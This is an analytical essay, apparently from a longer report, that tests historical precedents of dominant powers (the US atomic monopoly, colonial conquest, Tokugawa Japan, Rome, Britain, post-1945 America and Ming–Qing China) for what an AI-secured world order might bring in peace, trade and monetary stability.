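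Whether the comparison with hegemony holds could depend partly on how AI develops. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish gradual improvement in AI from abrupt jumps in capability. If progress is gradual, the leading state might be years ahead and still face independent rivals, much as the United States did in 2000. An abrupt jump makes a singleton more plausible. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in others. A state with that kind of lead might break one type of defence but remain vulnerable to everything else, roughly like the United States after 1945.

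### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks a similar period is beginning in AI, although he admits the analogy is imperfect. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months, so this monopoly would be much shorter than the atomic one.

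The United States first offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activities, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after these controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed if the agreement failed halfway, and they never settled the dispute.

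Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to pressure the Soviet Union into joining an international federation, threatening war if necessary. The American government did neither, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

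Ferguson calls American self-restraint in these years striking, but the government also had less power to act than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities and estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb was probably several years away, so there seemed to be no hurry.

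Weakness cannot fully explain American restraint. By the mid-1950s the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of the Soviet one, and President Eisenhower still rejected preventive war. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, at least against American allies. The United States never had a period in which it could have disarmed its rival without heavy losses. A decisive strategic advantage would give its holder that option, so the American record during the atomic monopoly may overstate how restrained the United States would be with such an advantage.

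The precedent of the American atomic bomb may also make an AI lead look more temporary than it would be. AI systems can already do part of AI research, whereas owning atomic bombs did not make American physicists better at designing the next ones.

Russell's later prediction is a reason to doubt that a single dominant power is inevitable. In *The Future of Man* (1951), he wrote that, unless something unforeseeable intervened, by the end of the century human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism, or one government would monopolize all the major weapons of war. None of these had happened by 2000. People who now expect AI to bring a worldwide monopoly on violence often reason as Russell did, that hostile powers cannot keep arming against each other forever without one of them winning.

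The nuclear standoff lasted because neither side found a reliable defence against the other's missiles or a safe way to destroy them. AI might provide either, and Russell would then have been wrong mainly about the date. But anyone who repeats his argument should explain why AI will break a stalemate that fifty years of weapons research did not. The stalemate was not necessarily safe, either. Pruet and colleagues, who consider the early Cold War the closest parallel to AI, describe harrowing close calls and a great deal of luck.

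### Conquest across a technical gap

Colonial conquest provides better examples of dominant powers that could use force with little loss to themselves. Amadori and colleagues quote a comparison from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm the others as Spain's Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire depended heavily on divisions among the empire's peoples and neighbours and on a chance epidemic, as well as on better weapons. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some guns and sixteen horses. The following year, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed several hundred of his men, despite their steel weapons. He returned with tens of thousands of allied warriors, mostly from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule, after smallpox had killed a large part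 of the capital's population. The city fell in August 1521.

The gap in later colonial wars was more clearly technical. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* on how steamships and quinine extended European military reach. Steamships carried troops up rivers, and quinine kept them alive in regions where malaria had killed earlier expeditions. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 men and lost fewer than fifty.

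Britain and France were among the most liberal countries in the world at the time, with parliaments, a free press and active humanitarian movements, yet they conquered much of Africa once it became cheap to do so. This weakens the argument that a democracy with superintelligence would leave other countries alone because it is a democracy.

The comparison may be too pessimistic in other ways. European powers often seized land to keep it from a rival, a motive that a state with no rivals would lack. Many colonizers also wanted land, gold or forced labour, which a country rich in AI and robots might not need from anyone. Most Europeans at the time regarded Africans as inferior, and annexing another country, which is now illegal, was much more common. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of being able to use force easily from those of the attitudes of the time.

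The size of the gap is another difference. Chinese AI companies are months behind American ones, not decades. But Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth twenty years of ordinary progress. In the 1890s, twenty years was a large gap, though not always a decisive one. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers and defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Whether weaker states could catch up in AI by buying or stealing technology would depend on what the leader allowed anyone to sell.

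### Tokugawa Japan and other closed worlds

None of the precedents so far shows what happens after one power has beaten every rival within reach. The nearest examples are countries that were once almost self-contained, such as Japan. Warring lords divided Japan for more than a century before Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified it in 1590. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control after Hideyoshi's death, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 to 1868.

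The Tokugawa order resembles the proposed worldwide monopoly on violence quite closely. More than two hundred lords kept their own lands, taxes, laws and soldiers, but the shogun limited each to one castle and forbade them to repair it without permission. From 1635 he made them spend alternate years in his capital, Edo, where their wives and heirs had to live permanently as hostages. The government banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and restricted European trade to a single Dutch post at Nagasaki. After it crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had more than two centuries with hardly any war.

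Some people suffered greatly under this peace. The shoguns tortured and executed Christians, tied families to hereditary ranks and allowed no lawful opposition. But towns grew, literacy spread and the lords ran their own domains with considerable freedom. The example suggests that a power can monopolise war without running everything, though it may have to restrict travel and foreign contact and hold hostages.

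Tokugawa Japan was never really a closed system, however. In 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that it open its ports. The shogun could not drive them away, and his weakness helped the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrow his government fifteen years later. A world order would face no foreign power from outside. It would also lack the common language and the shared exhaustion after a century of civil war that made Tokugawa rule easier to accept.

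Using Japan as an example repeats the problem of choosing regimes that lasted. The state of Qin unified China in 221 BC by defeating its last rival, but rebels destroyed its dynasty within fifteen years. Qin is offered as a model for world order much less often than Japan is.

### What people do with unchecked power

One can reply to the sceptics while accepting most of what they say. AI-secured dominance may differ greatly from hegemony as a relation between states, but people would still hold the power, assuming they kept control of their AI systems, and human greed, vanity and fear have not changed much since Rome. There is also much more evidence about how rulers behave when no one can stop them than about hegemons, because history contains hundreds of absolute monarchs and dictators.

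*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, cites Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. He thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others, and not only because of Roman virtue. But divided power at home did not protect foreigners. Polybius was with the Roman army that destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors into slavery. A country with excellent courts and elections could treat the rest of the world the same way, because the people it harmed would have no vote.

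Economists have studied why some autocrats take less than they could. A ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to let people keep part of what they produce. Suppose a country produces 100 when the ruler takes 40 percent, but only 30 when he takes 90 percent, because people stop working or hide their crops. He collects 40 at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one, so even a selfish ruler should prefer the lower rate.

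*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies this reasoning to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human ones. In its model, competition protects people who can flee to a rival AI, and those who cannot flee have some protection if the AI benefits from what they produce. The same logic would apply to a human ruler with AI, but only while the ruler needed other people's work.

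The reply works better for greed than for cruelty that comes from insecurity. If kings took what they could from their subjects even when they feared revolt, a ruler with no such fear would have even less reason to hold back. But Roman emperors often killed relatives and generals because they expected them to seize the throne, and Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot partly because he saw enemies everywhere. A ruler whom no one could overthrow might have less cause for such purges, although Stalin's fears far exceeded any real danger.

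So a single figure for relevance, like the 40 percent in the earlier calculation, is too crude. Someone might reasonably give an 80 percent chance that the historical evidence about greed will carry over to an AI-secured order, but only a 10 percent chance that the evidence about alliances will.

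## Were periods of dominance more peaceful?

Defenders of hegemony most often credit dominant powers with keeping the peace. Whether the historical record supports them depends heavily on which wars one counts.

The narrowest measure of peace is the number of wars between great powers, which are rare but can kill tens of millions. A wider one includes wars between any two states. Both leave out civil wars, revolts and most colonial wars, because one side was not a recognised state. Researchers can also count deaths per head of population from all kinds of war, or the years one state spent fighting, as Monteiro did for the United States.

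Conquest moves violence from wars between states to revolts within one. Suppose two kingdoms fight every ten years and lose 10,000 people each time. A third power then conquers both, and their people revolt every ten years with the same loss of life. Wars between states have fallen to zero, but just as many people die. A singleton would have no wars between states however it treated its subjects, so deaths would be a better measure of how peaceful it was, though they would still miss people who were too frightened to resist.

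Lists of the same kind of war also differ. Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, found that the main datasets correlate poorly with one another. But his preliminary tests of whether hegemony affects war gave much the same results whichever dataset he used. What researchers measure probably matters more than which list they use.

### Peace in the Roman sense

The Latin word *pax* meant something closer to a settlement after a victory than to an absence of fighting. It is related to the word for a pact, and the verb *pacare*, to pacify, often meant to subdue. In the record of his achievements that he left for display after his death, the emperor Augustus claimed to have pacified Gaul, Spain and Germany, which he had done with armies. He also boasted that the Senate had three times ordered the doors of the temple of Janus shut, which the Romans did only when victories had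 brought peace throughout the empire. In *Pax and the Politics of Peace* (2017), the historian Hannah Cornwell traces how politicians argued over the word as the Republic collapsed, and how Augustus turned it into an official justification for his rule.

Many people in the inner provinces did live in peace. The empire had no major civil war between AD 70 and 193, and a farmer in southern Gaul could live his whole life without seeing a battle. Most of the army was on the frontiers. One legion, about 5,000 men, was enough for Spain, and another was enough for all of North Africa west of Egypt.

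The frontiers were much more violent. German tribes destroyed three legions in AD 9, disproving Augustus's claim to have pacified Germany. Trajan conquered Dacia, in modern Romania, in two wars that ended in 106, and Marcus Aurelius spent much of his reign fighting along the Danube.

Some provinces also revolted. Tacitus wrote that Boudica's rebels in Britain killed about 70,000 people in AD 60 or 61 and that the Romans then killed about 80,000. Judaea revolted in 66, and the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70. It revolted again in 132, and the historian Cassius Dio put Jewish deaths in that revolt at 580,000. Ancient writers often exaggerated such figures.

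The empire also had no reliable way to choose a new ruler. Rival generals fought for the throne in 68–69 and 193–197. More than twenty emperors ruled in the fifty years after 235, and most of them died violently.

All this was probably still an improvement on the two centuries before Augustus, when Rome fought abroad almost every year and then descended into civil war. But Rome had started many of those foreign wars, so its dominance partly ended a problem its rise had caused. Other changes may also explain the improvement. Romans were exhausted by two decades of civil war, and Augustus kept the main armies and the great victory parades for himself and his family, so ambitious senators could no longer win fame by attacking foreigners. Historians cannot separate the effects of dominance from these other changes because they have no full list of Rome's wars and no similar region without a dominant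 power to compare it with.

### Britain's century

Britain's period of primacy looks best when measured by the share of years in which great powers were at war, the measure that defenders of hegemony usually choose. According to *The Past and Future of War*, that share was 95 percent between 1500 and 1700, 71 percent in the eighteenth century, and 29 percent from 1815 to 1914.

Great powers still fought several wars with each other. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War. France fought Austria in Italy in 1859, and Prussia unified Germany by beating Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05. By other measures, the century looks considerably less peaceful.

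| Measure | The record from 1815 to 1914 |
|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | Five, four of them between 1853 and 1871 |
| Other wars between states | Several large ones, including the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70), which killed a large part of Paraguay's population |
| Civil and colonial wars | Very frequent; the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64) killed perhaps 20 million people, mostly through famine and disease |
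| Deaths per head | The Taiping Rebellion alone may have killed about 1.6 percent of the world's population, probably a larger share than the First World War |
| Britain's own time at war | British soldiers fought somewhere in almost every year of Queen Victoria's reign (1837–1901) |

Many of Britain's colonial wars were a direct result of its power. It invaded Afghanistan in 1839, annexed the Punjab after two wars in the 1840s, crushed the Indian rebellion of 1857 and invaded the Zulu kingdom in 1879. In the South African War of 1899–1902, about 28,000 Boer civilians, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in British camps. Britain did not start the Taiping Rebellion, but it had weakened the Chinese government by defeating it in the first Opium War, and British officers later helped put the rebellion down.

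Britain's part in keeping the peace in Europe is also doubtful. It helped settle the crisis over Belgian independence in the 1830s without a general war. But in 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked it the next year, and Britain did not fight, because its small army could not have stopped them. Britain also stayed out of the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870.

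The timing also fits the theory poorly. No European great powers fought each other for 43 years after 1871, the longest such period in the century, yet Germany and the United States overtook British industry during those years. If a wide British lead had kept the peace, the middle of the century should have been the most peaceful part, but it was the least peaceful.

In 1990, K. Edward Spiezio tested the theory more systematically by comparing Britain's share of the great powers' resources with how often those powers fought between 1815 and 1939. Regressions over the same period give the theory mixed support. They cover militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. On some measures, the great powers had fewer disputes when Britain's economic and military capacity was greater, but the disputes did not follow the phases of rise and decline that Gilpin's theory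 predicts.

These tests cannot show what caused the pattern, because Britain rose and declined only once. Anything else that was stronger in the nineteenth century than in the 1930s would produce the same correlation. Trade, for example, grew until 1914 and then collapsed in the 1930s. After 1815 the great powers also met regularly to settle disputes, in an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe, and their leaders remembered how destructive the Napoleonic wars had been. Those memories might explain the calm before 1853, when many statesmen had lived through the wars, but they can hardly explain the calm after 1871.

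The choice of end date matters too, because a century that ends in July 1914 leaves out the First World War, which killed about nine million soldiers. Gilpin and Organski would blame that war on the decline of British primacy, so they would not count it against the peace that came before. But if an order breaks down in a world war, any assessment of that order has to include the war, unless the next dominant power can avoid declining.

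### Great-power peace since 1945

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, unless one counts Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953. This is the best evidence for an American peace, but about half of those years fell during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was the United States' military equal.

The Cold War was also peaceful only for some. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed well over a million people. There was less war among American allies, although El Salvador and Honduras fought a short one in 1969, and Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974.

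Nuclear weapons are the main rival explanation for peace between the great powers. That peace held with two superpowers and continued with one, so it does not seem to need a single dominant state, and nuclear weapons were present throughout. Democracy is a good explanation for peace between France and West Germany but not between Washington and Moscow. Trade cannot explain the superpower peace either, since the two traded very little. Nuclear weapons therefore fit the whole period better than any other explanation. But they spread at almost the same time as American power, and there has been no period of American primacy without them, so nobody can check whether American power alone would have kept the peace.

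Nuclear weapons explain much less about the smaller wars after 1991. The major arsenals existed throughout, so they cannot easily account for a fall in violence followed by a rise. Poleg's *Deaths in Organized Violence* shows deaths since 1989 peaking with the Rwandan genocide in 1994, declining in the 2000s, rising during the Syrian civil war and rising again in the 2020s.

Uppsala University's conflict data programme recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen were wars, meaning they killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. The eight included clashes between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. The Oslo peace institute PRIO also lists a conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, and names the United States as a party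 to some of the fighting in the Middle East.

About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, or roughly 3 in every 100,000 people. That total includes about 76,500 civilians whom governments or armed groups deliberately killed, many of them in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 of the year's roughly 153,000 battle deaths, or about 62 percent, so a single decision to invade can change the trend in deaths.

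The number of conflicts has the opposite problem, because a border clash that reaches the threshold of 25 deaths in a year counts as much as the war in Ukraine. The number can also be revised. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reported 61 conflicts for 2024, but Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, writes that 65 is six more than in any earlier year, which implies that the 2024 figure has been revised to 59 or fewer. Such revisions are much too small to affect the broad change. By Rustad's count, more people died in battle in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021.

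Violence was low in the 2000s, when the United States was far ahead, and rose as China caught up and Russia became more willing to fight. This seems to support Wohlforth, but in the 1990s many civil wars also lost their funding when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United Nations sent out far more peacekeepers. Some of the later violence followed from American actions. Islamic State grew out of the insurgency against the American occupation of Iraq, and Libya fell into civil war after NATO's intervention in 2011. The worst year, 1994, came near the height of American primacy, when the United States chose not to intervene in the Rwandan genocide.

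Wohlforth's theory also concerned only conflict between major powers, so it does not cover the war in Ukraine, which is not a major power. A rise in civil wars and massacres does not count against the theory either, and the relative peace of the 2000s only weakly supports it, because most of the decline was in a kind of violence that the theory did not cover.

### How often the United States intervened

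A dominant state may keep others from fighting while using force more often itself. The best data on this come from the Military Intervention Project, which covers every American military intervention abroad from 1776 to 2019. The project counts threats, displays of force and covert operations as well as fighting (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). It has about twice as many cases as the older dataset of militarized disputes. Each case has a documented narrative, and the project codes more than 200 variables so that researchers can study why the United States intervened and what happened afterwards.

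Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, report almost 400 US military interventions since 1776, half of them between 1950 and 2019 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. Based on a total of 392, the United States intervened roughly 1.1 times a year from 1776 to 1949, at most 2.4 times a year from 1950 to 1990, and at least 3.4 times a year from 1991 to 2019. It therefore intervened more often after it lost its only rival. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, use the same data to compare the Cold War and post-Cold War eras systematically.

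This fits Waltz's expectation that a state without a counterweight will use its power more freely. The location of the interventions fits it too. The largest regional share, 34 percent, took place in Latin America and the Caribbean, where American superiority has lasted longest and met the least resistance.

But a simple count gives very different acts equal weight. The invasion of Iraq counts as one intervention, and so might a naval show of force in which no one died. Some interventions also ended wars, as the bombing of Bosnian Serb forces helped to do in 1995. The United States may have had more reasons to act after 1991, since Yugoslavia and Somalia both fell apart that year. The project's variables should help researchers check this by comparing how Washington responded to similar crises before and after the Soviet collapse. They are less useful for estimating how many wars the presence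 of American forces prevented.

### East Asia under Chinese primacy

China was much stronger than its neighbours for most of the period from 1368 to 1841, so East Asia offers a test outside Europe and before nuclear weapons, modern democracy or industrial trade. Under the region's tributary system, the rulers of Korea and Vietnam sent missions that acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank. He formally recognised them as legitimate kings and otherwise mostly left them alone.

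The political scientist David Kang argues that the China-led hierarchy of early modern East Asia kept the peace because its members accepted it. *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu, 2016) concludes from Chinese and Korean records that relations between the states that shared Chinese culture were unusually peaceful. It attributes this peace more to a common Confucian view of rank than to China's superior strength.

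Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, studied Chinese dominance from Vietnam's side, using Vietnamese court annals that nineteenth-century scholars compiled from older sources. They found 279 violent incidents between 1365 and 1789, of which 31 percent involved outsiders. Nearly all the rest were revolts or struggles for the Vietnamese throne. Most of the fighting with China came during one occupation, from 1407 to 1428. Vietnam was at war with other states in 27 years by one of their figures and 39 by another, or 7 to 9 percent of the time. They conclude that Vietnam's rulers worried far more about rebels at home than about China.

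The annals don't give casualty figures for each incident, so the researchers had to judge from the descriptions which clashes were wars. They also say their data cannot show whether hierarchy causes peace, because Vietnam was in a hierarchical relationship with China for the whole period and there were no years without one for comparison.

Victoria Tin-bor Hui argues in *'Getting Asia right'* (2023) that East Asia's apparent peace depends on which wars Kang leaves out. By her account, Kang's 2010 book on the region lists six major wars but uses only two to judge how peaceful it was: the Chinese invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592. He excludes the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea and China's conquest of Xinjiang because he classes the Manchus and the Zunghar Mongols as nomads outside the Confucian world. The sixth war is the Opium War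 with Britain. The list omits China's defeat in Vietnam in 1788–89, although the later Vietnamese dataset includes it.

Kang's two wars cover 29 of the 474 years from 1368 to 1841, or about 6 percent. Counting all six wars and the one he omits raises the share to about 13 percent, even if Xinjiang counts for only the two years his list gives. The difference in deaths is much larger, since the conquest of Xinjiang included the killing of some 600,000 Zunghars. Hui also points out that Kang treats the Manchus as nomads when they attack China and Korea but as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang.

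Kang would reply that everyone knows the frontier was violent, and that he wants to explain why some states did not fight. That is a reasonable question, and the frontier helps him answer it, because peoples who rejected the Chinese order fought China much more often than those who accepted it. But the steppe peoples also had cavalry that could raid northern China, while Vietnam and Korea could seldom threaten it. Hui cites scholars who think the gap in power and the long distances would have made war unlikely even without shared beliefs.

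Hui also suggests that China learned from failed invasions. Chinese dynasties had tried repeatedly to recover northern Vietnam, which the Han had annexed in 111 BC, and they stopped regarding it as a lost province only after the Vietnamese drove the Ming army out in 1428. Korean kings were wary of China. King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming with complete sincerity, but also to strengthen their fortresses and store supplies. If she is right, the peace rested partly on the weaker side's ability to make conquest too difficult, which a decisive strategic advantage would remove.

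Peace between states also coexisted with terrible violence within them. The Elliott School of International Affairs describes a dataset by Nicholas Anderson of 2,889 battles inside Japan between 1467 and 1600. Hardly any would appear in a count of wars between Japan, Korea and China.

### How often one power wins

The examples so far all begin with a famous dominant power. A better test would start with regions where several states competed and trace what followed. Wohlforth, Kang, Hui, Deudney and others did this in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies that span more than two thousand years. The cases include the ancient Middle East, the Greek cities, India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome, and the Americas. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth present them at book length in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

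They found no general tendency for states to restore a balance. Assyria, Rome, the Mauryan Empire in India and the Chinese state of Qin all came to dominate the states around them, often because their neighbours acted too late or made separate deals with the conqueror. Balance lasted better where a conqueror could not govern what it took, or where contact with a wider world brought in new powers. Modern Europe, which supplied most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory, looks like an exception. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a scholar's summary of his review of four books, likewise concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory.

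The 2007 research shows that dominance is common and that other states often fail to prevent it, but it does not measure whether people were safer afterwards. The wars that produced these orders were often enormous, and a fair account has to include the deaths they caused. If a war of unification kills a million people and the resulting order saves 10,000 lives a year, that order must last a century to save as many people as the war killed, and Qin's lasted only fifteen years. A state that gained dominance through AI without a war would have no such deaths to offset. The American position after 1991 looks better than Rome's partly for the same reason.

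### Could the long peace be luck?

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller doubted there was any general decline of war to explain. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he examined how often states used force against one another from 1815 onwards and how deadly their wars became. The rate at which they used force rose for most of the period up to the end of the Cold War, then fell by about half. He found no comparable fall in how far wars escalated. If he is right, another war could still grow as large as the world wars.

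He argues that because most wars are small and a few kill more people than all the others together, a long gap between the largest ones is weak evidence of change. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random, with a 2 percent chance each year, there would still be about a one in five chance of going eighty years without one.

Luck is a much less convincing explanation for the absence of any great-power war since 1945. Great powers fought one another about five times in the century after 1815. At that rate, or about a 5 percent chance each year, an eighty-year gap would happen less than 2 percent of the time. The five wars were clustered rather than random, so the true chance of such a gap may be higher. Something has still probably made these wars rarer, but it is impossible to say how much was due to American power and how much to nuclear weapons.

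The fall in the use of force after 1991 also gives defenders of primacy some support, because it came just as the United States became the only superpower. Braumoeller, though, put more weight on international orders, meaning groups of states that accept common rules, usually under a leading power. He thought such orders reduce conflict among their members but can increase it between orders. The Cold War fits this well, since Western Europe was at peace while the two blocs fought through proxies elsewhere. The pattern was similar in East Asia, where China had long periods of peace with Korea and Vietnam but fought repeatedly on the steppe.

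An AI-secured order that covered the whole world would have no rival order to fight. Violence would come from revolts, like those in Roman Judaea, or from a struggle over who should rule.

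## Who gained from the public goods and who paid

Besides peace, defenders of hegemony credit dominant powers with open trade, stable money and, occasionally, costly efforts to end a great wrong. As the piracy example showed, a hegemon can provide the same good while leaving other states better or worse off. We therefore need to ask who received each good and who bore the burden of providing it, including the many who had no say.

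### Open trade

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner tested whether a hegemon opens the world's markets. He expected a rising hegemon to want open trade because openness raises its income and growth and gives it leverage over its partners. A large, advanced economy depends less on trade than its partners do, so it can threaten to close its market and would lose little by doing so. Krasner divided the years since 1820 into six periods and measured openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how much trade stayed inside regional blocs.

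| Period | The leading economy | World trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Became more open | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain, starting to slip | Became somewhat more closed | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, slipping further | Became more open | No |
| 1919–1939 | The United States, now the largest | Closed sharply | No |
| 1945–1960 | The United States, at its peak | Became more open | Yes |
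| 1960 to the early 1970s | The United States, losing ground | Became more open still | No |

Only half the periods fit the theory. The interwar years are the hardest to explain, because the United States had become the largest economy and yet raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner conceded that the United States may have been too small to open the trading system by itself. Its share of world trade in the late 1920s was only 26 percent larger than Britain's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about twice that of its nearest rival.

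He explained the poor timing by arguing that old policies strengthen the people who benefit from them. British free trade enriched the bankers of the City of London, who went on defending it, and gradually ruined the farmers who might have opposed it. American protection created industries with easy access to the congressional committees that set tariffs. The Depression finally changed how Washington made trade policy, but the United States did not lead until a world war pushed it to. This is plausible, but a theory that allows delays of several decades can fit almost any sequence of events, and two hegemons are too few to establish how long the delay should be.

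Other researchers doubt that Britain did much to open Europe's markets. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found Britain's behaviour generally inconsistent with the theory. Nye, in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899*, points out that British tariffs stayed above French ones until the last few decades of the nineteenth century. Britain's heavy taxes on wine, spirits and tobacco reduced French winegrowers' sales, though Douglas Irwin replied that they were mostly meant to raise revenue, not to protect British producers.

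Tena-Junguito, Lampe and Tâmega, in *How much trade liberalization was there in the world before and after*, collected tariffs on manufactures in 41 countries and colonies between 1846 and 1880. The data show liberalization starting before the Anglo-French treaty of 1860, from which historians usually date free trade in Europe, and tariffs falling across much of the world. Britain looks typical of this group. It may still have led by example, but critics have long complained, as Lacher and Germann (2012) note in *Before Hegemony*, that hegemonic stability theory never explains how British economic strength produced an open order.

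Britain used its power to lower tariffs where governments could not refuse. The economic historian Williamson includes gunboats and the loss of tariff autonomy among the influences on 150 years of tariff policy. British treaties held import duties to about 5 percent in China and 3 percent in Siam. In India, Britain set the tariff itself. In 1896 it taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5 percent so that an equal duty on imports would not give those mills an advantage over Lancashire's.

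Empire also raised trade among its own members. *Trade and Empire* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2008) used more than 21,000 observations of trade between pairs of countries and colonies from 1870 to 1913. It found that belonging to the same empire roughly doubled trade, after allowing for distance, population and other influences. Common languages, shared currencies and preferential tariffs help explain the increase. The effect did not seem to depend on whether the ruler was Britain, France, Germany, Spain or the United States. Spain was no longer close to being a hegemon, so the extra trade probably came from imperial rule rather than hegemony. The extra trade was a club good, limited to members of the empire, but some of it rested on coercion, so a colony could trade twice as much without being better off.

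Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hegemonic Globalization* that even voluntary trade can leave a country worse off. In their model, countries prefer different policies on everything from product standards to forms of government, and trade costs less between countries whose policies are similar. A large economy draws the others towards its own policies. Trade and average welfare rise, but the countries whose preferences are furthest from the hegemon's can lose.

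A weaker state can choose to join a hegemon's order and still end up worse off than before. In an example with invented numbers, a country gains 6 from trading with its neighbours under rules it likes. Its neighbours then adopt the hegemon's rules. If the country refuses to follow them, its trade is worth only 2. If it follows them, its trade is worth 9, but it loses 5 by living under rules it dislikes, which leaves 4. It joins because 4 is better than 2, even though it had 6 before its neighbours changed their rules. Scholars who treat consent as a sign that weaker states benefit from an order have to allow for cases like this.

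In the same model, a hegemon threatens to cut off trade only when it is medium-sized. A small hegemon would attract too few followers with such a threat, and a very large one does not need to make it. If a hegemon makes no open threats, it might therefore be generous, or it might just be large enough not to need them.

Broner and colleagues checked parts of the theory against 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020. Powerful states signed a disproportionate number of them, and pairs of countries that signed more treaties went on to trade more. This is decent evidence that hegemons lead other countries to align their policies, but it doesn't show which countries would have preferred to be left alone.

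### Stable money

Kindleberger expected a leader to stabilize currencies and lend in a crisis. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, the economist Barry Eichengreen asked whether Britain and the United States had done this. He found that their dominance sometimes helped, but that monetary stability also always depended on cooperation.

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed weight of gold. Britain adopted it officially in 1821 and was almost the only country using it for the next half-century. Most other countries joined in the 1870s, when new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation in countries that still coined silver. Britain was an attractive example, but it did not impose the system on them.

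London was still the centre of the gold standard. By one estimate, traders settled about 60 percent of world trade in sterling. When the Bank of England needed gold, it raised its interest rate, and money flowed in from abroad. Central banks on the Continent then raised their own rates to protect their reserves. Together, these increases drew money out of poorer countries outside Europe, whose financial markets were too small to compete. Most of the currency crises happened in those countries. Eichengreen concludes that only the countries at the centre enjoyed the gold standard's stability, and that Europe's financial powers maintained it collectively.

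Britain was also an unlikely lender of last resort. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was more likely to need a loan than to provide one. In 1931, when Britain was struggling to stay on the gold standard, it borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris. The loans were not enough, but a group of creditors had done some of what Kindleberger wanted from a single leader.

Eichengreen also built a model in which the hegemon pays smaller countries to cooperate rather than forcing them to. Two countries share a fixed exchange rate. Either can devalue to shift 5 units of output from its partner to itself, but each devaluation does 12 units of damage to the system, which the two bear in proportion to their size. Equal countries would each bear 6, so neither gains by devaluing. A country with only a quarter of the total economy would bear 3, for a net gain of 2. Its large partner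 would lose 14, with 5 in output and 9 in damage. By retaliating, the large country would regain the 5 but suffer another 9 in damage, so it does better to pay the small one a little more than 2 to keep the exchange rate fixed.

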